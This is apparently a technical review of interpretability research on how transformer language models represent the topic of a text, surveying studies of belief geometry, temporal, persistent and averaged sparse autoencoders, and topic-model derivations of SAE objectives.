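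In the experiment most similar to the topic case, each sequence consisted of random points inside one of 784 fixed rectangles on a grid. The probe identified the correct rectangle for 87.3 per cent of sequences with 20 points and 99.5 per cent with 50. When the grid lines were unevenly spaced, accuracy fell to 66 and 88.5 per cent, respectively. On a PCA map of the hidden states, sequences from rectangles in similar positions lay close together, although the transformer had received only the points.

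Small transformers can do this kind of inference very accurately. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), they matched the exact posterior probabilities to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, while networks of the same capacity without attention had errors orders of magnitude larger.

### How topics get into embeddings and attention

None of this explains how training produces such hidden states. Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, explain it for a very simple case, a one-layer transformer and topics that share no words. Their model fills in missing words, as BERT does, instead of predicting the next one. *Deep de Finetti* derives the same average over beliefs for missing words in exchangeable text, so Li and colleagues' account probably extends to next-word prediction, but they prove it only for missing words.

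Li and colleagues first fixed the attention so that every position received the plain average of the document's embeddings, and trained only the embeddings. This model scores each candidate word for a gap by the dot product of its embedding with the average. So "judge" scores highly in a legal document only if its embedding has a large dot product with those of words like "court" and "appeal". They proved that in the best solution, dot products are larger on average between words on the same topic than between words on different topics.

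Next they fixed the embeddings at right angles to each other, so that the embeddings couldn't learn topics. Topic structure then appeared in the value matrix, which determines what attention passes on from each word. In the best solution, each word raises the scores of words on its own topic relative to all others. Given that matrix, the best attention pattern gives more weight, on average, to words on the same topic. So either the embeddings or the attention layer can learn the topics if the other can't.

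When all the attention matrices were trained together from values near zero, the value matrix grew for about 400 steps while attention stayed almost uniform. Attention became selective only after that, because attention weights depend on the product of the query and key matrices, and while both are close to zero, changing either has almost no effect. These stages usually aren't visible with common default settings.

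Li and colleagues also looked for the pattern in pretrained models. They fitted 100 LDA topics to Wikipedia, kept words that were typical of one topic, and divided the average for pairs of different words on the same topic by the average for pairs on different topics:

| Model | Embedding similarity (ratio) | Attention weight (ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
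| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| BERT with random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A ratio becomes large whenever unrelated words have a similarity close to zero, so the large ratios don't show that RoBERTa separates topics far better than BERT. The last row is more informative. Repeated words let a probe find topics even in an untrained GPT-2, but this test compares different words. The random network shows no topic structure here, so any topic structure in the trained models must come from training.

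A model might represent topic just from learning which words appear together. In BERT, same-topic word pairs had more similar embeddings than the word pairs that occur together most often (0.47 against 0.32), but slightly less attention between them. Li and colleagues conjecture from this that co-occurrence counts can't fully explain the pattern, though they call the comparison preliminary.

### Predicting without stored topics

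A model can also predict well on topic-model data without having learned any topics. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study documents that each have one of $D$ topics, with a vocabulary of $K$ words. One good strategy is to learn the topics and average over a belief, as in the example above. Another is to count the words in the current document. If word $a$ has appeared $C_a$ times among the first $t$ words, this strategy predicts it with probability

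$$\frac{C_a + 1}{t + K}$$

Counting works equally well for topics that never appeared in training, but it needs roughly $K$ words of context before it improves much on a uniform guess. A model that has learned the topics needs only about $\log D$ words to identify the right one.

One-layer transformers behaved as if they had learned the topics when the training data had 32 of them, and behaved like the counting rule when it had 8,192. According to the theory, a model learns the topics once the number of training words is well above $D \times K$, which is roughly the number of probabilities that define the topics. A model would therefore tend to learn broad topics like law, which appear in a huge number of training documents, and rely on counting for very rare ones.

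Hidden states would cluster by topic under either strategy, so clusters can't show which one a model uses.

### Why undecided texts lie between groups

A belief can be anywhere between certainty and complete doubt, and the hidden states seem to reflect this. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on several kinds of sequence, including rolls of biased dice. In tests with three possible causes, such as three dice, the hidden state at position $t$ was approximately

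$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu_{x_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at that position, and $\nu_{x_t}$ depends only on the current token. The vector $\theta_k$ is the shift from the average that cause $k$ produces once the context is long. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to 1, and they closely matched the correct belief. With three dice, the vectors $\theta_k$ form the corners of a triangle. A sequence lies near a die's corner when the context clearly identifies that die, and inside the triangle when it doesn't. In the two-topic example, the document's position after "patient" and "evidence" would be two-thirds of the way from law to medicine, although the document is entirely about one of those topics.

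Yan and colleagues found a similar shift in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using fictional speakers instead of topics. As the number of statements in the prompt by one of three speakers increased from 0 to 128, the weight on that speaker rose from 1/3 to 0.95. They had no exact belief to compare this weight with, so the result is weaker evidence than the dice experiment.

A text's topic usually becomes clearer as the text gets longer. Under the assumptions of Cagnetta and Christensen, the probability of a wrong topic falls exponentially with the number of words, at a rate that depends on how much the topics' vocabularies differ. If the odds of medicine start even and each word of a medical document adds 0.1 to their logarithm on average, the probability of medicine is about 0.73 after 10 words and 0.99 after 50. The probability rises more slowly in real documents, because their words aren't independent.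 An article that uses "court" once is likely to use it again, so the tenth occurrence adds little evidence about the topic.

Averaging over tokens delays the movement towards the corners, because the average includes early tokens, where the topic is less certain. With the same numbers, the last token of a 20-word text has a weight of 0.88 on medicine, while the average over all tokens has 0.73. For 100 words, the average reaches 0.93. Short texts should therefore lie between the groups more often than long ones, which may be another reason Del and colleagues found cleaner clusters for documents than for sentences. A long document that combines medicine and law still stays between the groups, because the topic estimate sharpens around a mixture of the two.

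The final layer may be arranged differently. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove in *I Predict Therefore I Am* that the vector from which a model computes its next-word probabilities is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the probabilities in the belief. Their proof assumes ideal training, text that almost determines the hidden concepts, and single words that reveal little about them. In the example of steady evidence, going from 50 to 100 words barely changes the probability of medicine but doubles the log-odds from 5 to 10. Texts on one topic would then spread along a line according to their length instead of gathering at a corner. The results from Yan and colleagues concern middle layers, so both descriptions could be right.

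### Real text and real models

The largest gap in the argument is that text isn't exchangeable. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how much better Llama-3.1-8B predicts a passage when the preceding text is intact than when its words are scrambled. The benefit of word order at distance $d$ fell roughly as $1/d$ and was still positive near 1,000 tokens. But when Barenholtz shuffled whole sentences, leaving each intact, the harm to prediction approached zero beyond about 100 tokens. So distant sentences are close to exchangeable, even though the words inside them are not. This fits a suggestion in *Deep de Finetti* that text may be exchangeable at some levels but not at others.

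Distant text also helps prediction in ways that have little to do with topic. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia and replaced a block of 512 context tokens with the 512 tokens before it in the same article, which usually had a similar topic. This removed 55 per cent of the block's benefit for predicting the next 256 tokens, and 69 per cent for the 256 after those. Deleting everything in the block except its nouns removed less than 15 per cent. Much of the benefit probably comes from particular names and things, so the pressure to represent topic in general may be fairly weak.

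Large language models are also imperfect at updating beliefs. If a perfect Bayesian predictor continues a sequence by sampling from its own predictions, its forecast shouldn't drift on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that language models meet this condition over short samples of exchangeable data but drift over longer ones. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount early in a repeated game and by too little later. If the same happens with topics, a model's beliefs about the topic of a long document will be less sharp than the theory predicts.

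Finally, even if a model infers the topic accurately, its hidden states may not form visible groups. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight values, arranged in a ring, influenced its choice of words. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear probe identified the current value 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The eight values also formed a ring in the hidden states, but the ring wasn't visible in the first two principal components once Jerpelea excluded tokens that came after a switch. Jerpelea suggests that this is because the variable matters little for prediction, so ordinary features of language take up most of the hidden state. Topic probably matters more for prediction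 than this variable did, so its groups may be easier to see.

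## How is document context spread over the tokens of a text?

A model that infers the subject of a text has to keep that information in the hidden states of at least some tokens, but an average over all tokens doesn't show which ones. Suppose the average for a 100-token chemistry article has a chemistry component of length 1. Every token, even "the" and "of", could have a component of length 1. Or five full stops could have components of length 20 while the other 95 tokens have none. Or each hidden state could represent only its own word. The chemical words would then move the average towards chemistry, as they do in an average of plain embeddings, even though no token's hidden state held information about the article as a whole.

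In that last case, topic would be a statistic that researchers create by averaging, just as the average family can have 1.7 children although no family does. We need evidence about single tokens to find out which case applies.

### How much the earlier tokens explain

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how well the hidden states of earlier tokens can stand in for the current one. They used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection. For the token at position $t$, they took the $w$ hidden states before it and found the weighted sum of them that comes closest to $h_t$. If $P_w h_t$ is this closest match, the share of variance that the context explains is

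$$\frac{\sum_d \text{Var}\big[(P_w h_t)_d\big]}{\sum_d \text{Var}\big[(h_t)_d\big]}$$

where $d$ runs over the dimensions and the variance is taken over many texts. With a window of 500 tokens, the share reached 80 per cent.

Some of this would happen with any 500 vectors. Gemma's hidden states have 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions capture 500/2,304, or 22 per cent, of a vector on average. Using 500 hidden states from an unrelated article would capture more than that, because hidden states share dominant directions across all texts. Only the amount captured beyond what the unrelated article's hidden states capture is specific to the text.

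That excess doesn't have to come from topic either. If the current token is "the", a window of 500 tokens contains roughly 25 earlier occurrences of "the", whose hidden states help to rebuild the current one. Repeated names and sentence patterns help in the same way. The method also fits new weights at every token, so the share can be high even if no component stays constant through the text.

A second measurement suggests that context builds up as the text goes on. Lubana and colleagues took the hidden states at one position in $M$ different texts, scaled them to length 1 and put their dot products in a matrix $G$. They then estimated the number of directions in which the texts differ at that position as

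$$\frac{M^2 - M}{\lVert G \rVert^2 - M}$$

where $\lVert G \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared dot products. If all texts have the same hidden state there, every dot product is 1 and the estimate is 1. The more the texts differ, the smaller the dot products and the higher the estimate. It rose steadily with position, as we would expect if later tokens hold more information about their own text. But that information could be of any kind.

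Lubana and colleagues also trained a model to split each hidden state into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer builds the predictable part from earlier tokens, and an SAE encodes what is left. Training minimises the error of the two parts together, with a limit on how many features the novel part can use. On web text, the predictable part made up about 80 per cent of the reconstruction by vector length but accounted for only 17 per cent of the variance, while the novel part accounted for 66 per cent. The two measures probably differ because length includes the direction all hidden states have in common, while variance ignores it. If so, much of the predictable part is the same in every text.

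The predictable part changes slowly. To show this, they treated the hidden states of a short story as a signal and split it into slow and fast frequencies with about equal energy. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how similarly each code and each half of the signal arrange the tokens. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54.

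However, the slow component can also follow scenes that last only a few sentences. In 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event, tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes and tokens from different events didn't. The event can change while the subject stays the same, as when a story about a family holiday moves from a train to a beach.

### Features that neighbouring tokens share

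*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) tests single tokens more strictly. Its SAE reads each hidden state separately, so anything it finds must be present at that token.

They set aside a fifth of the features as high-level. The high-level features have to rebuild the hidden state as well as they can by themselves, and the other features help with what remains. A further training term makes the high-level features similar at neighbouring tokens. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, drawn from many texts. If $z_t^{(i)}$ holds the high-level features of the later token in pair $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the term is

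$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens swapped. It is small when each token's features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other pairs. The denominator matters because features that never changed at all would otherwise be a perfect solution.

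This term rewards any feature that two neighbours share and most other pairs lack, whether that is topic, language, an author's style or a recurring name.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the features on the last 20 tokens of MMLU questions. On a t-SNE map for Pythia-160M, the high-level features grouped the tokens by subject and by question. The remaining features grouped them mainly by part of speech, as did the features of a comparable SAE without the extra term. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, probes predicted subject and question better from the temporal SAE than from other SAEs, and predicted part of speech as well or only slightly worse.

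Single tokens therefore hold some information about subject, but part of it may come from the words themselves rather than their context. A token like "enzyme" indicates biology before the first layer adds any context. Repeating the test only on words such as "the" and "of" would remove this source of information.

The result of a test on joined texts is harder to explain by the current word alone. The input was a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, one after another. The most active features mostly switched at the boundaries, but some stayed active in the next, unrelated text. The earlier text couldn't have this effect if each hidden state recorded only its own word. This is a single sequence, but it suggests that individual tokens carry context, including context that no longer applies.

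### Features with a memory

The designer of a temporal SAE must choose in advance which features should change slowly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes a method that learns this during training.

They first checked whether ordinary SAE features persist. After a feature became active at one token, they measured how strongly later hidden states still pointed in its direction, on a scale where 1 means as strongly as at the start and 0 means no more than usual. In natural documents, the typical value was clearly above 0 after 512 tokens. In control texts made of sentences from different documents, it fell to about 0 well before that. The value decayed roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and $\tau^{-0.9}$ in the controls, where $\tau$ is the number of tokens since the feature became active. At these rates, the value after 100 tokens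 is 23 per cent of the value after one token in natural documents and 1.6 per cent in the controls.

The sentences in the control texts are as coherent as any others, so the difference must come from the surrounding document. Attention could have brought in context, but the cause could also be repetition, since a later mention of enzymes activates the feature by itself.

In a persistent SAE, each feature $j$ keeps a running average $u_{j,t}$ of its activations $a_{j,t}$:

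$$u_{j,t} = \lambda_j u_{j,t-1} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}$$

The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from these running averages as $\hat{h}_t = W_{\text{dec}} u_t + b_{\text{dec}}$, and training minimises the squared error $\lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert^2$ with about 20 new activations per token. The coefficient $\lambda_j$ is learned with the other parameters and grows if retaining feature $j$ helps to rebuild later hidden states.

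Most features ended up fast. Luo and colleagues call the top 1 per cent slow. Their examples of slow features include cosmology and population-based cancer research, while fast features respond to strings such as "U.S. Pat. No.". Even the slow features decay quickly. The examples from Gemma-2-2B have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92. At 0.92, the running average loses half its value after about 8 tokens, and at 0.77 after fewer than 3. Such a feature can stay active through a long document on one subject only if later hidden states keep activating it, which again suggests that the context is available at later tokens.

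To see whether the slow features follow the subject, they joined one sentence each from biology, physics, business ethics and politics questions into a single sequence. They then measured how much more similar two tokens were when they came from the same sentence:

| Representation | What it reads | Similarity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, running averages of slow features | Current and earlier tokens | 0.57 |
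| Temporal SAE, high-level features | Current token | 0.14 |
| Persistent SAE, activations of the same slow features | Current token | 0.03 |

The gaps of 0.57 and 0.14 aren't directly comparable because the two representations contain different information. The persistent SAE's advantage comes from accumulating activations over several tokens. Among the representations that use only the current token, the temporal SAE has the larger gap.

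Accumulation alone can produce most of such a gap. Suppose the activations were pure noise, every $\lambda_j$ were 0.9 and each sentence had 25 tokens. The running averages of two tokens $k$ positions apart would have a similarity of $0.9^k$, because they include many of the same activations. The similarity would average about 0.47 within sentences and 0.07 between them, a gap of 0.4 without any information about subject. Luo and colleagues also subtracted the mean of the sequence before computing similarities, which would widen this gap to about 0.5. If every $\lambda_j$ were 0.8, the gap would be about half as large.

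Their probes provide better evidence. They joined longer segments from different MMLU subjects and held entire documents out of training, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a document. A probe on the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as one on features chosen using subject labels. Probes on the same number of fast or random features did much worse. A running average also removes noise, which helps any probe, but it can't create information about the subject of an unseen document.

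Luo and colleagues got less encouraging results for temporal SAEs than Bhalla and colleagues, who introduced them. Bhalla and colleagues reported that in Pythia-160M, the largest jumps between neighbouring tokens were smaller for high-level features (0.09) than for the others (0.17). Luo and colleagues trained their own temporal SAEs on nearly the same model and found larger jumps for high-level features (0.18) than for the others (0.11). The two groups' results agree for Gemma-2-2B. The separation into slow and fast features may therefore depend on details of training.

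### A state that predicts its own future

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, isolate the slow component by prediction. An encoder $f$ reads all the hidden states so far at one middle layer and compresses them into a state of 128 numbers. A second network $T$ then predicts the next state from the current one alone. Training minimises

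$$\big\lVert T\big(f(h_1, \dots, h_t)\big) - \bar{f}\big(h_1, \dots, h_{t+1}\big) \big\rVert_1$$

where $\bar{f}$ is a copy of the encoder that follows it with a delay. Details of the next word are hard to predict, so the encoder can lower the error by leaving them out and keeping what changes slowly. An encoder that gave the same output for every text would have no error at all, but earlier work on image models found that comparison with a delayed copy usually avoids this outcome.

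When tokens from MMLU questions were mapped and coloured by subject and by part of speech, the raw hidden states and SAE features grouped mainly by part of speech, while the extracted states grouped mainly by subject. In another test, Pythia-160M processed a text that moves from a football goal to a rainstorm to a library. The raw hidden states at the word "and" lay close together whatever the scene, but the extracted states at the same tokens lay near the other extracted states from their own scene.

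So a map of raw single-token states can show hardly any grouping by topic even when the states contain topic information, because part of speech causes larger differences between tokens. This fits the low similarity that the first section's example predicts for single tokens on the same topic.

The learned state doesn't show how much context each token holds, because the encoder has access to the whole text so far and could compute something like an average itself. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared it with an average of the last four hidden states. That average also moved smoothly, but it blurred the boundaries between scenes, which the learned state kept sharp. A temporal SAE, which reads only one token, didn't separate the scenes in their test. This is further evidence that context is faint in any single hidden state, at least in a model this small.

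The slow state can also reflect the stage of a task rather than its topic. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the same kind of encoder on GPT-OSS-20B while it solved mathematics problems, and grouped the states into 12 clusters. The clusters corresponded to steps such as restating the problem, manipulating symbols and checking candidate answers.

### SAEs trained on averages

All these methods try to find a slow component among the hidden states of single tokens. Der and colleagues instead average first and look for features afterwards. They worked with turns, meaning single messages by a user or an assistant in real chatbot conversations. For each turn they computed the average hidden state $m$ at a layer about 70 per cent of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained an SAE to minimise

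$$\lVert m - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(m)) \rVert^2$$

The comparison was an ordinary SAE with the same number of features, trained on single tokens from the same data. Two other designs combined averages and single tokens. The nested version is one SAE that rebuilds single tokens with all its features, but half of those features must also be able to rebuild the average on their own. The decoupled version uses two separate SAEs, one for the average and one for each token's difference from it.

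Der and colleagues measured the squared error as a share of the squared length of the original vectors, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than an output of all zeros:

| SAE | Error on averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Trained on single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The SAE trained on averages reconstructs single-token hidden states less accurately than an output of all zeros would, and the SAE trained on single tokens has more than twice its usual error on averages. So the average lies in a region where single-token hidden states are rare, and isn't just a typical hidden state with a little noise removed.

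The nested version is more informative about what tokens and averages have in common, because it nearly matches both specialists. Der and colleagues ranked its features by their total activation over the tokens of a turn, and about 99 per cent of the top 128 came from the half that has to rebuild averages. These features are therefore also active at single tokens, as we would expect if the tokens share components with their average. However, training also requires this half to help with single tokens, and summing activations favours features that are active often.

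The low error of 0.097 may overstate how well the SAE captures information about a particular turn, because the denominator includes the direction that all hidden states share. An SAE can reproduce that direction without any information about the turn.

### What the averaged features describe

Der and colleagues compared the features themselves by having a language model write a short description of each one, then running two tests on 2,000 new turns.

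In one test, a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw descriptions of a turn's strongest features and had to pick that turn out of ten, where guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time. It succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time with features of the average, 87.0 per cent with single-token features ranked by total activation, and 95.0 per cent with single-token features ranked by their highest activation.

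The other test compared how well the features described each turn. Claude first summarised the turn in 24 fields, and the judge then chose which of two feature lists covered the summary more completely. It chose the averaged features over the single-token features with the highest activations in 79.7 per cent of comparisons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results that summarises the same project, gives the figure as 77 per cent.

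The judge's preference depends on the prompt. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to get answers in a fixed format, its preference for the averaged features fell to 50.6 per cent, about chance. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, still preferred the averaged features with either prompt, by 67.8 and 84.4 per cent. The similarity between feature descriptions and summary fields, which doesn't require a judge, was only slightly higher for the averaged features, at 0.663 against 0.617.

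The design of the test may favour the averaged features too. The instructions for the summary ruled out quoting or paraphrasing the turn, so specific words and names couldn't matter much. Only a few of the 24 fields concern subject, while others cover tone, structure, intended audience and how certain the writer seems. The averages contain much more than topic. For example, when an assistant gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle, one averaged feature represented incorrect answers to puzzles about digits, which the single-token features missed.

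Some of the features also work on texts much longer than the training turns. One example is a research paper on drawing grass in computer graphics, which has 30,000 tokens, about 150 times as many as the training turns. The averaged features for this paper included computer graphics, numerical methods and academic writing. The single-token features missed computer graphics. Der and colleagues picked this example and one other from about 50 documents, so we can't tell how often the averaged features work on texts this long.

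### What averaging discards

Averaging discards each token's difference from the mean and the order of the text. If a message deals with a contract and then with a chemical reaction, its average can't show which came first or whether the message treats them in turn or together. A name that appears once in 500 tokens contributes one five-hundredth of its hidden state to the average, so it is nearly lost unless attention has copied information about it to later tokens.

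Single-token features are better for identification because a turn is easiest to recognise by its rarest detail, and ranking features by their highest activation brings out that detail.

Topic and style, rather than detail about individual turns, could account for most of the 74 per cent score for averaged features, because the nine wrong options were random turns, mostly on other subjects. If turns were spread evenly over 24 topics, a judge who knew only the topic and guessed among the matching texts would be right 83 per cent of the time. Real conversations are less evenly spread, so such a judge would score lower on them. Nine wrong options on the same subject would be a much better test of whether the features describe the particular document or only its topic.

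### Grouping by document and grouping by topic

The same ambiguity affects most of the evidence on the slow component. Two tokens from one article share its topic, names, author and layout, and any of these could make their hidden states similar.

Bhalla and colleagues can separate the two because they labelled each token both by subject and by question. A representation could group tokens perfectly by question and still scatter the questions of each subject at random. When they changed the training, the two kinds of information changed separately. Instead of always pairing a token with its immediate neighbour, they paired it with a random earlier token from the same text, up to about 25 tokens back. This changed the accuracy of probes in Pythia-160M as follows:

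| Label | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question | +0.11 |
| Subject | −0.02 |
| Part of speech | −0.10 |

Training features to last longer therefore produced more information about which text a token came from, but no more about the text's subject. This makes sense because the training term rewards features that distinguish one text from the others in the batch. A batch may contain several questions about biology but only one about a particular experiment with peas, so the experiment distinguishes that question better than its subject does.

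Document identity also limits how similar averaging can make two texts on the same topic. In an extension of the first section's example, each hidden state has a topic component of length 1, a document component of length 2 and token noise of length 5, all at right angles. The average of 50 tokens then has a squared length of 1 + 4 + 25/50 = 5.5. Two such averages from different halves of one document have a similarity of 5/5.5 = 0.91, while averages from two documents on the same topic have a similarity of 1/5.5 = 0.18. Longer texts can raise the second figure to 0.2 at most, because the document component doesn't average out.

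The joined sentences of Luo and colleagues and the changing scenes of Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't separate topic from document, because each subject or scene appears in only one passage. A better sequence would contain two biology passages from different sources with a physics passage between them. The slow component should return to nearly the same place for the second biology passage if it represents topic, and move somewhere new if it represents the document. The subject probes on unseen documents are the best evidence so far that part of the component returns, but a probe can find a small topic component even when the document component is much larger.

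### Is context stored at full stops?

The methods so far are consistent with context being spread thinly over many tokens, but there is also evidence that models collect it at particular ones. Der and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the hidden state at a full stop holds summary information about the preceding sentence that other positions lack. They also cite Geva and colleagues, who found that when the name of a person or thing spans several tokens, information about that person or thing collects at the last token of the name.

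A plausible reason is that any later token can attend to the full stop, so a model doesn't need to store a summary of the sentence anywhere else. The full stop is also a convenient place for the summary because it comes after the whole sentence and has little meaning of its own to represent.

Luo and colleagues' results partly support this view. After correcting for how common each kind of token is, they found that slower features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones at nouns. The activations of slow features were also uneven before the running average smoothed them. Their largest jumps scored 0.21 in Pythia-160M and 0.26 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.15 for the features of ordinary SAEs. So even features that describe a lasting subject such as cosmology don't seem to be steadily active throughout a passage.

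But a feature can activate unevenly even if the context is present at every token, because an SAE with a memory doesn't need to record the same subject each time. If "the" and "telescope" both carried a cosmology component, the running average could supply it for both after a single activation at the previous comma.

Both views may be right. Summaries at full stops could hold the details of a sentence, while most tokens carry a weaker component for subject or style. Feature directions persist over hundreds of tokens in natural documents, and some features remain active after the text has changed, which both support the idea of a weaker component.

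If topic is stored mainly at full stops, averages that leave them out should cluster by topic much less well. If it is spread evenly, averages of five full stops should cluster no better than averages of five other tokens from the same text. Both averages need the same number of tokens because an average of 5 contains over four times as much noise as an average of 95. The other tokens should also come from the same parts of the text as the full stops, since later tokens have more context.

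A fair test also has to leave out the hidden state at the first full stop when its norm is extremely large, as it can be in models such as Llama 2 7B. Including it could make full stops look useless for storing context, even if all the others held good summaries.

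## Are topics separate groups or mixtures?

A clustering algorithm assigns each text's vector to one group, near that group's centre. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the same vector as a weighted sum of directions, several of which can be present at once. The choice between them matters most for texts with two subjects, such as an article on medical law.

### A text between two centres

Suppose each text's averaged representation has only two coordinates. Medical texts center on (4, 0) and legal texts on (0, 4), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. An article on medical law lies at (2.2, 1.8).

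If topics are separate groups, the article has to belong to one of them. It is 2.5 from the medical centre and 3.1 from the legal one, so k-means assigns it to medicine. A Gaussian mixture with two equal clouds gives a probability of 0.83 that the article came from the medical cloud. This probability doesn't measure how much of the article is about medicine, since it would rise to 0.998 for the same article position if the clouds were half as wide.

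If topics are directions, the article has 2.2 units of medicine and 1.8 units of law, or 55 and 45 per cent. A text at (1.1, 0.9) has the same proportions at half the strength.

The two pictures also differ on how common such articles should be. If topics are groups, only about 4 per cent of medical texts should lie as far from the centre of their group as this one does. If the groups were half as wide, the share would be about two in a million. If topics are directions, texts can lie anywhere between the two topics, and how many do depends on what people write about.

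However, mixtures can look like groups when most texts are nearly pure. LDA draws each document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, and the parameter $\alpha$ sets how evenly documents mix their topics. With two topics and $\alpha = 1$, every mixture is equally likely, so 20 per cent of documents are more than nine-tenths about one topic and another 20 per cent are between 40 and 60 per cent medical. With $\alpha = 0.1$, these figures become 81 and 4 per cent. A map would then show two dense groups joined by a thin bridge of mixed documents, although the same process generated every document. A researcher who collects only drug leaflets and legislation leaves out the documents that form the bridge.

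Finding clusters doesn't rule out mixtures. Finding related subjects close together, as in Doimo and colleagues' tree of exam subjects, doesn't either, because that can happen with separate groups or mixtures. The main advantage of mixtures is that they are more compact, because fifty directions can describe any combination of fifty topics, while a clustering needs up to 1,225 extra groups just for the pairs.

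### A topic model for vectors

Girrbach and Akata turn the mixture picture into a precise model, which they call a continuous topic model. It generates the vector $x$ of a text in four steps:

1. Draw the topic proportions $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions $N$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$. Contributions play the part of words.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic $k$ according to $\theta$, a vector $w$ from a Gaussian around that topic's direction $\mu_k$, and a strength $\lambda$ from a gamma distribution. The contribution is $\lambda w$.
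4. Add up all the contributions, plus a little Gaussian noise.

LDA adds up words, so its output is a list of word counts. Here the output is a point in the model's vector space, and its expected position is a weighted sum of the topic directions.

This model leads to an SAE under three assumptions: there are very many contributions, each very small; all contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction; and the total strengths of different topics are independent once $\theta$ is fixed.

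Let the strengths have shape $\alpha_0$ and rate $\beta$. As $\rho$ grows and $\alpha_0$ shrinks, with their product approaching a constant $\kappa$, the total strength $S_k$ of topic $k$ approaches a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$. The total over all topics, $s$, then has shape $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is large, each topic's share of the total is close to $\theta_k$, so Girrbach and Akata replace $S_k$ by $a_k = s\theta_k$. This gives

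$$x = Wa + \varepsilon$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, with variance $\sigma^2$. An SAE's decoder has the same form, with $a$ as the feature activations.

The most probable explanation of $x$ is the pair of $s$ and $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wa\rVert^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

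The first term is the reconstruction error. Setting $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1 removes the logarithms. Since $s$ is the sum of the activations, what remains is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x - Wa\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_k a_k$$

This is the training objective of an SAE with an $L_1$ penalty, which penalises the sum of its activations. The argument is looser for SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features, where Girrbach and Akata replace the probabilities of different activations with a rule that every text has the same number of active topics.

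### How restrictive are the assumptions?

The derivation requires a large $\kappa$ in one step and $\kappa = 1$ in another. With $\kappa = 1$, the shares in a text can be far from $\theta$. If $\theta$ is half medicine and half law, 41 per cent of the texts would get more than nine-tenths of their strength from one topic. With $\kappa = 100$, the shares stay within about 0.05 of one half, but the objective contains $-99\log s$, a term that favours a particular total strength and that no standard SAE includes.

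A fairly simple repair is to look for the most probable activations $a$ instead of the most probable pair of $s$ and $\theta$. With $K$ topics, this change of variables adds $(K-1)\log s$ to the objective, so the logarithms of $s$ cancel when $\kappa = K$. SAEs have thousands of features, so $\kappa = K$ is large enough for the approximation to work, at least for topics with a sizeable share.

Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 is harder to defend. The SAEs in Girrbach and Akata's main experiments have 3,072 features. If all mixtures of 3,072 topics were equally likely, the largest topic in a typical text would make up about 0.3 per cent of it, so almost no text would have a main topic. The SAE still has only a few active features for each text, because the most probable explanation of a text can be much sparser than the mixture in a typical text generated by the model. Values of $\alpha_k$ below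 1 would produce realistic texts, but the last term of the objective would then go to minus infinity as any share approaches zero, so there would be no well-defined best explanation.

It is also a strong assumption that a topic always points in the same direction. Texts on heart surgery and on vaccines are both medical, but they probably differ from the average text in somewhat different directions. An SAE can handle this by having several medical features, each narrower than a topic in the ordinary sense.

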